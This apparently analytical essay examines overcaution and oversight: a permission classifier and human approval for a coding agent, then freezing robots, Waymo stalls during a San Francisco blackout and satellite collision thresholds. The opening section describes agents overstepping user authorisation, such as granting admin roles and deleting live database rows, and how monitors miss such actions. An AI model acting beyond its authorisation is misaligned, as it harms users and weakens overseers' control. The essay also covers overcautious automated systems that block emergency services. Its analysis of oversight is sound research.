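| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

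If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles alarm fatigue in hospital nurses. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor timed the change. Fatigue during the session can't be the main problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have arrived with the habit of approving, or not understood the commands.

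These results suggest that careless approval loses far more protection than switching prompts off does. If users stop 13.6% of dangerous commands when they see prompts, and a quarter of sessions have no prompts, users stop about 10% of dangerous commands overall (0.136 × 0.75). Forcing everybody to keep prompts on would raise that only to 13.6%. The calculation assumes that all sessions are equally dangerous and that users behave like the testers.

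Asking people about fewer actions may be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer tires. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but the testers' figures allow a rough check. A reviewer who stops 17% of the dangerous actions on a short list stops more in total than one who stops 5% of those on a long list, provided the short list includes at least 30% of the dangerous actions on the long one, which a reasonable classifier could easily achieve.

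The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if the command ran. A developer might be more careful with a project that took months to write. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, so the study could have either underestimated or overestimated how careful developers are.

People did much better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who decided on every action separately blocked 59.6% of these.

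The people in Yan's study probably did better partly because the prompts used plain language, there were only 18 of them, and nearly 40% of the actions deserved a refusal. The professional testers saw a single planted command among dozens of ordinary ones. Higher stakes don't explain the difference, because the actions in Yan's study were milder than a clearly dangerous command.

Yan also tested whether people would do better if they set rules in advance. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the prompt appeared. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Seeing fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random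 assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

### A classifier with two stages

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to prompts. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review afterwards with version control. A classifier checks the remaining actions, including most commands and web requests.

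The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence the decision. It has to determine whether the user authorised the action, not just whether the action would help with the task. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked the agent's attempt to assign a role with full administrative control.

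Each check has up to two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block the action if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage considers the same information and reasons step by step before deciding.

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had done something risky that the user hadn't authorised.

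| | Safe actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed | False blocks in 500 checked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | About 42 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 2 |

The last column assumes that nearly all 500 actions are safe. The second stage can release an action that the first stage flagged but can't catch one that the first stage allowed, so adding it can only increase the misses. It releases about 95% of the flagged actions that are safe and about 11% of those that overreach.

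Step-by-step reasoning seems to make the classifier better at telling safe actions from overreaching ones, not just more lenient. In the textbook model with two bell curves, the gap between the two kinds of action is about 2.9 standard deviations for the first stage and about 3.6 for the full pipeline. If one checked action in 1,000 were overreaching, about 1% of the first stage's blocks would be justified, compared with 17% for the full pipeline.

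The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false-block rate. It represents about nine of the 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

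*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports outside tests of the permission checkers in three coding agents, including Claude Code. When requests were deliberately vague, the checkers often allowed actions they should have flagged and flagged actions they should have allowed. They made far fewer errors when the request stated its limits.

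### Why a false block costs little

A needless prompt stops the work until a person answers it, and makes that person a little more likely to approve the next one without reading it. When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job. It usually finds one, so the false block leads to one more attempt and the user may never hear about it. A false alarm from Fable 5's misuse classifiers, by contrast, burdens the person asking the question.

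Letting the agent try again after a block causes little disruption only if false blocks are rare, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Anthropic accepted more misses by adding the second stage, but without it, long tasks would soon have brought back the prompts that people were approving without reading.

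False blocks can still make the agent's work worse, because it may use a clumsier solution or leave part of the job undone. Anthropic's error rates don't measure how often either happens.

Customers' reports can make the classifier look more accurate than the evidence supports. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers (Vorwerck, 2026), the software company Gusto says that about 10% of its sessions included a block. The article treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block even if the agent never does anything dangerous. To show that the classifier is useful, Gusto would need to say how many of the blocks were correct.

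The same article says Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This shows a large drop in the conservatism users experience. Anthropic also says that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but teams that chose to adopt it may already have been more productive.

### Careful reviewers and ordinary ones

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action carefully. In August, it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, and said the mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. Both statements can be true, because the August comparison was with how people usually review actions. Going by the tester study, a reviewer would have to stop more than 89% of dangerous commands to beat the classifier, and the average tester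 stopped 13.6%.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged. Another model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison would also be misleading if the monitoring flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

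Anthropic built the classifier, sells the product and commissioned the tester study, so it had an interest in the result. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the planted commands and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that even a large bias in the study would probably leave the classifier ahead of an ordinary reviewer. It's much less clear that the classifier would beat an attentive expert.

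*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that people should review only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome.

Current versions of Claude Code start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode. Auto mode ignores the very broad permission rules that many users had written, which restores checks those users had effectively turned off. Users can still choose another mode, including one without prompts.

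Some developers go back to manual approval for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. Anthropic still recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes. Someone reviewing a few actions they already consider dangerous may well be more careful than a tester on a fiftieth routine prompt, but the tester study didn't measure that kind of review.

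## Robots and self-driving cars that stop too often

A robot or driverless car that stops may be in somebody's way, whereas a coding agent that stops to ask a question just leaves the computer's files as they were. Engineers often treat stopping as the safe fallback, and their proofs usually cover only collisions, so a stopped car can block an ambulance without violating the guarantee.

### Staying where nothing can force a collision

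Engineers can find the safe states for a filter with reachability analysis. A state includes the positions and speeds of everything that matters. The engineers start by listing every state that counts as a collision. They then add every state from which a disturbance or a person could bring about a listed state in the next fraction of a second, whatever the robot does. They repeat this step until they find no new states. The finished list contains every state from which something could force a collision, and a robot that starts outside it can always stay outside. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, mentions a related idea, the inevitable collision state, from which every manoeuvre ends in a crash.

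The length of the list depends on what the engineer assumes other people might do. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and takes a second to stop, and the engineer assumes that any pedestrian may start running at 3 metres per second in any direction at any moment. Such a runner could always catch the robot, so the engineer counts only collisions that happen while the robot is moving. The robot may then move only if nobody is within 3 metres of the spot where it would come to rest. In a crowd with one person per square metre, a circle of that radius would contain about 28 people. If the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second, the radius shrinks to 0.6 metres, but the circle still contains about one person on average. The robot therefore hardly moves, although few people would sprint at it.

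### An 83-metre gap on the motorway

A self-driving car can't guarantee safety against everything that other drivers might do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car with others on all sides can't stop them from hitting it. Forbidding that situation, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, assumes that other drivers make only reasonable mistakes. It guarantees that the car will never cause an accident, though the car may still be in accidents that others cause.

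For following another car, the model assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes. The follower takes some time to respond and may even be speeding up in the meantime, then brakes until it stops. The minimum safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the follower's greatest acceleration during it. The follower brakes at a rate of at least bᵣ, and the car ahead brakes at no more than b_f.

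Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 15.4 metres before it brakes and 124.0 metres while braking, and the car ahead covers 56.3 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 83 metres, or 2.8 seconds of driving at the initial speed.

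| Assumptions | Safe gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 83 m | 2.8 s |
| Follower responds instantly | 56 m | 1.9 s |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 21 m | 0.7 s |
| Both cars brake at 4 m/s² | 27 m | 0.9 s |
| Car ahead can stop dead | 139 m | 4.6 s |

Most of the 83 metres comes from assuming that the car ahead can brake twice as hard as the follower. Faster computers would help much less, since even an instant response would leave a gap of 56 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that the model's rules for driving along a lane prevent collisions and are optimal, so the caution comes from the assumptions rather than the formula.

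The two braking figures are unlikely to occur together, though each may be reasonable alone. A wet road reduces both cars' braking, so a follower that can manage only 4 m/s² will rarely be behind a car that can manage 8. If both cars have equally good brakes and tyres and use all the available grip, a gap of 31 metres is enough on any road with friction of at least 0.3, even if the follower doesn't know the friction. The remaining 52 metres protect against a mismatch between the cars, such as worn tyres on the follower. A company that maintains its own fleet can rule out much of this mismatch. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also say that a robotic car can assume stronger braking than a typical human driver can. They want regulators to set these values because the choice trades safety against traffic flow.

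Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap. If a five-metre car merges into the middle of the 83 metres at the same speed, the follower is left with a gap of 39 metres. Under the model's basic single-lane rule, the follower must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. It brakes for about 1.3 seconds and slows from 30 to about 25 m/s, although nobody ahead has braked.

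Restoring the full 83 metres delays the follower by only about 1.5 seconds, so 20 such merges would delay it by half a minute. The braking is the bigger problem, because it is unpleasant for passengers and may surprise the driver behind. A designer could make the car drop back gently instead, but the proof would not cover the car until it had restored the full gap. Under the model, drivers are responsible for cutting in recklessly, but the follower still has to restore the gap.

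### Robots that freeze in crowds

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give another example of excess caution, a car that changes lanes only when the gap is so large that nobody else has to adjust. It might never find such a gap in heavy traffic, where human drivers merge by relying on others to let them in.

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied the same mistake in robots that move among pedestrians. When a crowd is complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. They called this the freezing robot problem.

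Predicting individual people more accurately can keep a robot from stopping too often in a sparse crowd, but Trautman and Krause argued that it doesn't solve the problem in a dense one. Many researchers tried this approach because uncertainty seemed the obvious cause. A simple planner assumes that each person will keep walking at the same speed, with some random variation. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area where each person might be, until these areas cover the room.

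Trautman's thesis gives the proof. It assumes the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk and treats those paths as fixed, so the robot has to find a route through the space they leave. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths fill the space, and even the best route gets worse without limit. Uncertainty can only make this worse, because it adds places where somebody might be. Even without a dense crowd, two people walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder can force it into a long detour, although they would have moved apart to let it through.

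Accepting more risk does not fix this. If the robot knows every person's path and treats it as fixed, each route has a collision probability of either 0 or 1, so lowering the required confidence from 99.9% to 90% leaves the same routes blocked. The robot is too cautious because its model does not account for people making room for one another.

A robot could instead assume that everyone will get out of its way, but Trautman warns that this would make it obnoxious and potentially dangerous. His alternative predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. It starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, and multiplies their probabilities. For every pair at every moment, it also multiplies by

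1 − α exp(−d²/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, this factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are 3h apart. Combinations of paths that bring people too close therefore become very unlikely. A combination in which two people each step slightly aside for the robot may be quite likely, and the robot follows its own part of the most probable combination. If somebody keeps walking straight at it, the new observations outweigh the expectation that they will cooperate, and the robot goes round them.

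Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At close to one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot that did not expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to avoid them.

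The more cautious assumption therefore made the robot both less safe and less useful. But this was a slow robot in one university cafeteria, and a car that wrongly expects someone to give way can do far more damage.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the conclusion that robots need a model of how people avoid collisions together. Other methods partly solve the problem without one. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) had a robot predict where it was likely to freeze and steer around those areas, which helps only if there is another route. In difficult tests, the robot froze over 80% less often than with earlier methods.

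### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars on the road.

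In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that the first traffic signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal and the remote workers fell behind, so some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day wherever the power was back.

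Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops lasting at least two minutes in which the car needed outside help, as the regulator defines it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stops, not cars. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, which Waymo denies, the cars would have crossed more than four dark signals per stop.

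Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving itself away. That makes many of them look unnecessary, but some cars may have needed the remote worker's answer before they could move safely. Waymo says it can't tell without reviewing each stop.

A false alarm that delays one car by a few seconds can cause gridlock if hundreds of cars raise it at once. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all of them were serving San Francisco and each request took one minute, cars would hardly wait at 60 requests a minute. At 80, the backlog would grow by ten a minute, and a car joining the queue after half an hour would wait more than four minutes. Waymo couldn't predict this from average demand on ordinary days, because a blackout makes cars request help at the same time.

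City officials described the effects at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

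People behind an overcautious robotaxi can't switch off its caution, so they have to drive round it or move it. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that first responders moved by hand, but The Voice reports that the head of emergency management said responders had moved many. The problem dates back to at least 2023, when the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* showed that the fire department had already logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year.

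Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the blackout, which would have slowed traffic even without robotaxis. Waymo's own contribution is hard to measure because, according to SFCTA, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". But the software and the staffing were parts of the same safeguard, since a rule that makes a car wait for a person is only practical if enough people are available.

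Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The freezing robot makes a similar mistake when it plans as if nobody will respond to it.

### Fewer questions at dark signals

After the outage, Waymo began telling its cars when they were in a blackout, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars can do this without necessarily taking more risk. Suppose that on an ordinary day one traffic light in 10,000 is dark, and the car mistakes one working light in 10,000 for a dark one. A light that looks dark is then really dark only about half the time, so it makes sense for the car to ask for confirmation. In a blackout where nine lights in ten are dark, a light that looks dark really is dark more than 99.99% of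 the time. The car can therefore require the same confidence as before and still ask far less often.

Waymo said in its filing that it can now mark a region as blacked out, and that a sudden rise in questions about dark signals triggers an internal alert. At the hearing, it said it had also adjusted the driving system, trained its hotline staff further and set priorities for urgent problems. It would not say how many cars each remote worker supports or when it would have more capacity. Marking a blackout helps only with a hazard that Waymo has already identified. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

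### Have the cars become more assertive?

Waymo had started to make its cars less cautious before the blackout. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". For example, they would now cross a double line to get past a stopped delivery truck. One woman had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at a junction without fully stopping. According to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025), Waymo confirmed that it had changed the programming. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* quotes the company as saying it needed the change to expand in busy San Francisco.

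Evidence from 2026 shows that the cars still cause obstructions:

- In July, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on Independence Day, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports.
- The same month, Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, described proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.
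- In November, Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service before a series of storms. Its cars had held up traffic during flooding the week before, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*.

Other reports suggest that excess caution isn't the only problem. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists as well as disrupted emergency responses. On 17 November, California ordered Waymo off its freeways as an "imminent hazard", after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). A car could create such a hazard by driving into a work zone or by stopping in a live lane, so the order alone doesn't show that the cars had become too aggressive.

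These reports don't show whether the average Waymo drives more assertively than it did a year ago. That would require measuring, for example, how long the cars wait at junctions or how small a gap they accept. A car can also be too cautious in a flood and not cautious enough near a cyclist, and moving a single threshold would fix one problem while making the other worse. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that, as Waymo expands to 15 American cities and beyond, its cars keep encountering situations for which they have no scripted response.

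### The safety record

Pixel Envy argues that making Waymo's cars assertive is a mistake, because their good safety record probably comes from being cautious and deferential. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer with injuries. In San Francisco, the reduction in crashes was only 35%.

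The full study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers were, and ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often. Needless braking may still cause some of the crashes in which Waymo's cars are hit from behind, which could be one reason why the 40% reduction is much smaller, but it doesn't cancel out the benefit.

These figures don't measure how much of the benefit comes from caution. IIHS's president noted that human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted, and a computer avoids those problems even when it drives assertively. The data also ends before the reported change in driving style.

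Waymo's own *From the road* (2026) gives more recent figures, reporting 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles to the end of March 2026. The next update gave the same percentage over 270 million miles to the end of June. If the human crash rate and Waymo's methods stayed the same, the reduction during those three months must have been between about 75% and 90% for the total to still round to 82%. So if the cars did become more assertive, their injury record had not become much worse by the middle of 2026. This calculation doesn't cover close calls or blocked ambulances.

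We can also use the safety record to estimate the harm done by taking the cars off the road. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the 270 million miles, or about three fewer per million. At those rates, we would expect about three more injury crashes if a pause moved a million miles of travel to human drivers. But Waymo's cars have driven most of their miles in ordinary conditions, so the rates may not apply on a flooded street, where a pause could well prevent more harm than it causes.

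## Chance constraints and satellite collision avoidance

The 83-metre motorway gap is so long because it protects against a combination of braking figures that hardly ever occurs. A designer could instead require the car to avoid a collision in all but one in a million emergency stops. Engineers call such a requirement a chance constraint. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced the idea in 1959 for industrial planning, where a firm might aim to meet demand in 95% of weeks instead of every week.

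In symbols, a chance constraint is

P(g(x, w) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where x is the plan, w is whatever the planner can't predict, g is positive when the plan breaks the limit, and δ is the accepted risk.

### How a stated risk shrinks a margin

Suppose a robot drives beside a wall, and its position error towards the wall follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The robot hits the wall if the error is larger than the distance it planned to keep. To limit the risk to 5%, it has to plan to stay 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.82 metres, from the wall, because the error exceeds that distance 5% of the time.

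| Requirement | Margin |
|---|---|
| At most a 5% risk at one moment | 0.82 m |
| At most a 0.1% risk at one moment | 1.55 m |
| At most a 1% risk over 50 steps, split evenly | 1.77 m |
| No collision for any error up to 3 m | 3 m |

If the error really follows the bell curve, widening the margin from 1.55 to 3 metres cuts the chance that the error exceeds it from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. But the wider margin also keeps the robot out of every corridor narrower than 6 metres.

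### Splitting the risk between steps

An engineer usually cares about the risk of a whole trip. The simplest way to limit it is to give each step a share of the allowed risk. The chance of at least one collision can't be greater than the sum of the chances at each step, so 50 steps with a risk of 0.02% each have a total risk of at most 1%. This limit holds however the errors at different steps are related, but it often makes the margin larger than necessary.

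A robot that misjudges its position at one step will probably misjudge it similarly at the next. If the error stayed the same for the whole trip, a margin of 1.16 metres would be enough for a 1% risk. The 1.77-metre margin would then give a total risk of 0.02%, a fiftieth of what the engineer was willing to accept. Splitting the allowed risk evenly also gives some of it to steps where the robot is nowhere near a wall. If only five of the 50 steps pass close to one, each of those can have a risk of 0.2%, and the margin falls to 1.44 metres.

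Controllers can avoid splitting the risk by checking whole paths. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a small drone with a load hanging from it at an unknown length. The controller draws many possible lengths, simulates the planned flight with each, and records how close each flight comes to an obstacle. It then uses conformal prediction to calculate how many simulated flights must stay clear. For a 5% risk, 95 out of 99 is enough. A 0.1% risk requires at least 999 simulations.

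### Planning without a known distribution

Engineers often know the range of an error but not how likely each value is. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a budget of uncertainty, which limits how many quantities can take their worst values at once.

Their example is a container with a weight limit and 200 items to choose from, each of which may weigh up to 10% more or less than listed. Planning for every item to be at its heaviest reduces the value of the load by 5.5%. Planning for about 37 of the 200 to be at their heaviest reduces it by only 1.54%, and the chance of exceeding the weight limit is still below 0.6%. The benefit grows with the number of items, because independent errors largely cancel out. To keep the risk at about 1%, a planner needs to plan for about 34 items out of 200 to be at their heaviest, but only 105 out of 2,000.

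These probabilities assume that the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. If the warehouse scale reads 10% too low, every item is heavier than listed, and a budget of 37 doesn't protect the container. Yu and Fan's safety filter, which caps the total disturbance over time, also assumes that disturbances rarely stay at their worst.

The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, uses recorded examples instead of an assumed range. The planner finds the best plan that would have worked in every example. For the robot beside the wall, it uses the largest of N recorded position errors as the margin. The chance that this margin leaves a risk above 5% is at most 0.95 to the power of N. With 135 recorded errors, that chance is below 0.1%, whatever the shape of the distribution. Limiting the risk to 0.1% with the same confidence takes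 6,905 recorded errors.

If the errors follow the bell curve, the largest of 135 will typically be about 1.3 metres. An engineer who knew the curve would need only 0.82 metres, about half a metre less.

A plan with more adjustable numbers needs more examples. If it has d of them, a sufficient sample size is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

where ε is the accepted risk and β is the chance that the sample misleads the planner. With ten adjustable numbers, a 5% risk and β at 0.1%, the planner needs 677 examples. The formula applies only to convex problems, in which a blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Steering round a post isn't one of them, because passing it on the left and on the right are both safe, but the average of the two paths hits it.

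### When satellites move out of the way

Satellite operators use a probability threshold to decide when to dodge other satellites and debris. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) reports that they used to rely on the predicted miss distance alone. Because they didn't know how accurate the prediction was, they had to use very large safety distances. These caused so many false alarms that operators assessed collision risk only in special circumstances, so most satellites got no protection from the method.

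NASA's Space Shuttle programme developed the present calculation, which accounts for the accuracy of the prediction. Most objects in orbit pass each other so quickly that their paths are nearly straight during the encounter, so the software can work in a flat plane perpendicular to the direction of approach. It uses a bell-shaped probability distribution over that plane to describe where one object might be relative to the other. The collision probability is the share of the distribution that falls inside a circle with the objects' combined radius. Operators typically move a satellite if this probability is above 1 in 10,000.

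The largest operator, SpaceX, uses a threshold about 330 times lower. In a filing to the American communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) says its Starlink internet satellites move when the probability of collision is above 3 in 10 million. They also follow rules based on miss distance. Between December 2025 and May 2026, they made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, or one every 76 seconds. Older satellites averaged about 36 manoeuvres a year each, and newer ones about 46.

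The number of Starlink collision-avoidance manoeuvres has risen quickly. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 144,404 for the six months to May 2025, up from 50,666 in the previous six months. The website Altagrove reports 148,696 for the six months to November 2025. The fleet also grew, and de Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* points out that SpaceX lowered the collision probability that triggers a manoeuvre, so these figures don't show how much more dangerous the orbits have become. Under an earlier threshold of 1 in 100,000, according to Space Intel Report, the company reported only 2,219 manoeuvres in six months.

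Almost all of these manoeuvres turn out to be unnecessary. If the computed probabilities are right, manoeuvring at a collision probability of exactly 3 in 10 million prevents about one collision per 3.3 million manoeuvres. This false alarm rate is very high by the standards of a hospital ward or a coding agent, but SpaceX has chosen to accept more false alarms.

The operator of a large fleet has good reason to use a stricter threshold. Suppose a satellite has ten close passes a year, each with a collision probability of 1 in 100,000. Under the usual threshold, its operator would ignore all of them and expect a collision about once in 10,000 years. An operator with 10,000 such satellites and the same threshold would expect about one collision a year.

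### Who pays for a strict threshold

SpaceX bears most of the burden of its own caution. It says the manoeuvres carry "considerable cost" and that in most cases it moves its own satellite. Other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months, excluding moves under agreements that divide the responsibility. Starlink satellites moved 1,809 times for a single Chinese satellite. In the filing, SpaceX also urges the regulator to make competitors publish the same data, so it has an interest in appearing more careful than they are. The comparison is hard to check because few other operators have to report their manoeuvres.

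Automation makes the strict threshold practical. Starlink satellites use an autonomous avoidance system, according to Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. If an engineer spent an hour on each manoeuvre, SpaceX would need about 200 engineers doing nothing else. They would also have to stay attentive while approving more than a thousand manoeuvres a day, nearly all of them unnecessary. The behaviour of the testers who supervised coding agents suggests that the engineers would stop paying attention.

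The manoeuvres also interrupt Starlink less than they would a scientific mission. Hejduk, Snow and Newman explain in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that moving a NASA satellite can leave a gap in its data until it returns to its normal orbit, and that a thruster may stick. Frequent manoeuvres also use fuel, which shortens the satellite's life. A threshold that suits SpaceX could therefore be far too strict for a space telescope.

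A strict risk limit doesn't help when the satellite lacks good data about the other object. SpaceX lists 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of them, predictions for the other object were late, inconsistent or inaccurate. The other three happened because the website that distributes collision warnings was down.

### Why poor tracking can look like safety

The main objection to the threshold is that worse tracking can lower the computed probability of a collision, an effect engineers call probability dilution. Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson made this argument in 2019.

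Suppose two satellites would collide if their centres came within 10 metres of each other, and the tracking data predicts a miss of 500 metres. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in each direction across the plane. When σ is much larger than 10 metres, the collision probability is approximately

(R²/2σ²) exp(−m²/2σ²),

where R is the combined radius of 10 metres and m is the predicted miss. The first factor falls as σ grows, because the same amount of probability covers a larger area. The second rises, because a large error could turn a predicted miss into a hit.

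| Tracking error (σ) | Computed probability of collision | Direct hits caught at 1 in 10,000 | Direct hits caught at 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2 in 100 million | 98% | 99.99% |
| 350 m | 1.5 in 10,000 | 76% | 99.9% |
| 1 km | 4 in 100,000 | 0% | 99.4% |
| 10 km | 5 in 10 million | 0% | 40% |

An operator using the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 would move the satellite if the error were 350 metres but not if it were 1 kilometre, even though the larger error leaves less reason to believe that the satellites will miss. With a 1-kilometre error, the computed probability of a collision would stay below the threshold even if the data predicted a direct hit.

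The last two columns use a formula from *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* (Morris, Hejduk and Newman). It gives the probability that the tracking data would lead to a manoeuvre if two satellites were going to collide. For a threshold T, that probability in this example is 1 − 2Tσ²/R², or zero if that is negative. SpaceX's threshold can still trigger a manoeuvre with tracking errors about 18 times as large, so a stricter threshold offsets much of the dilution.

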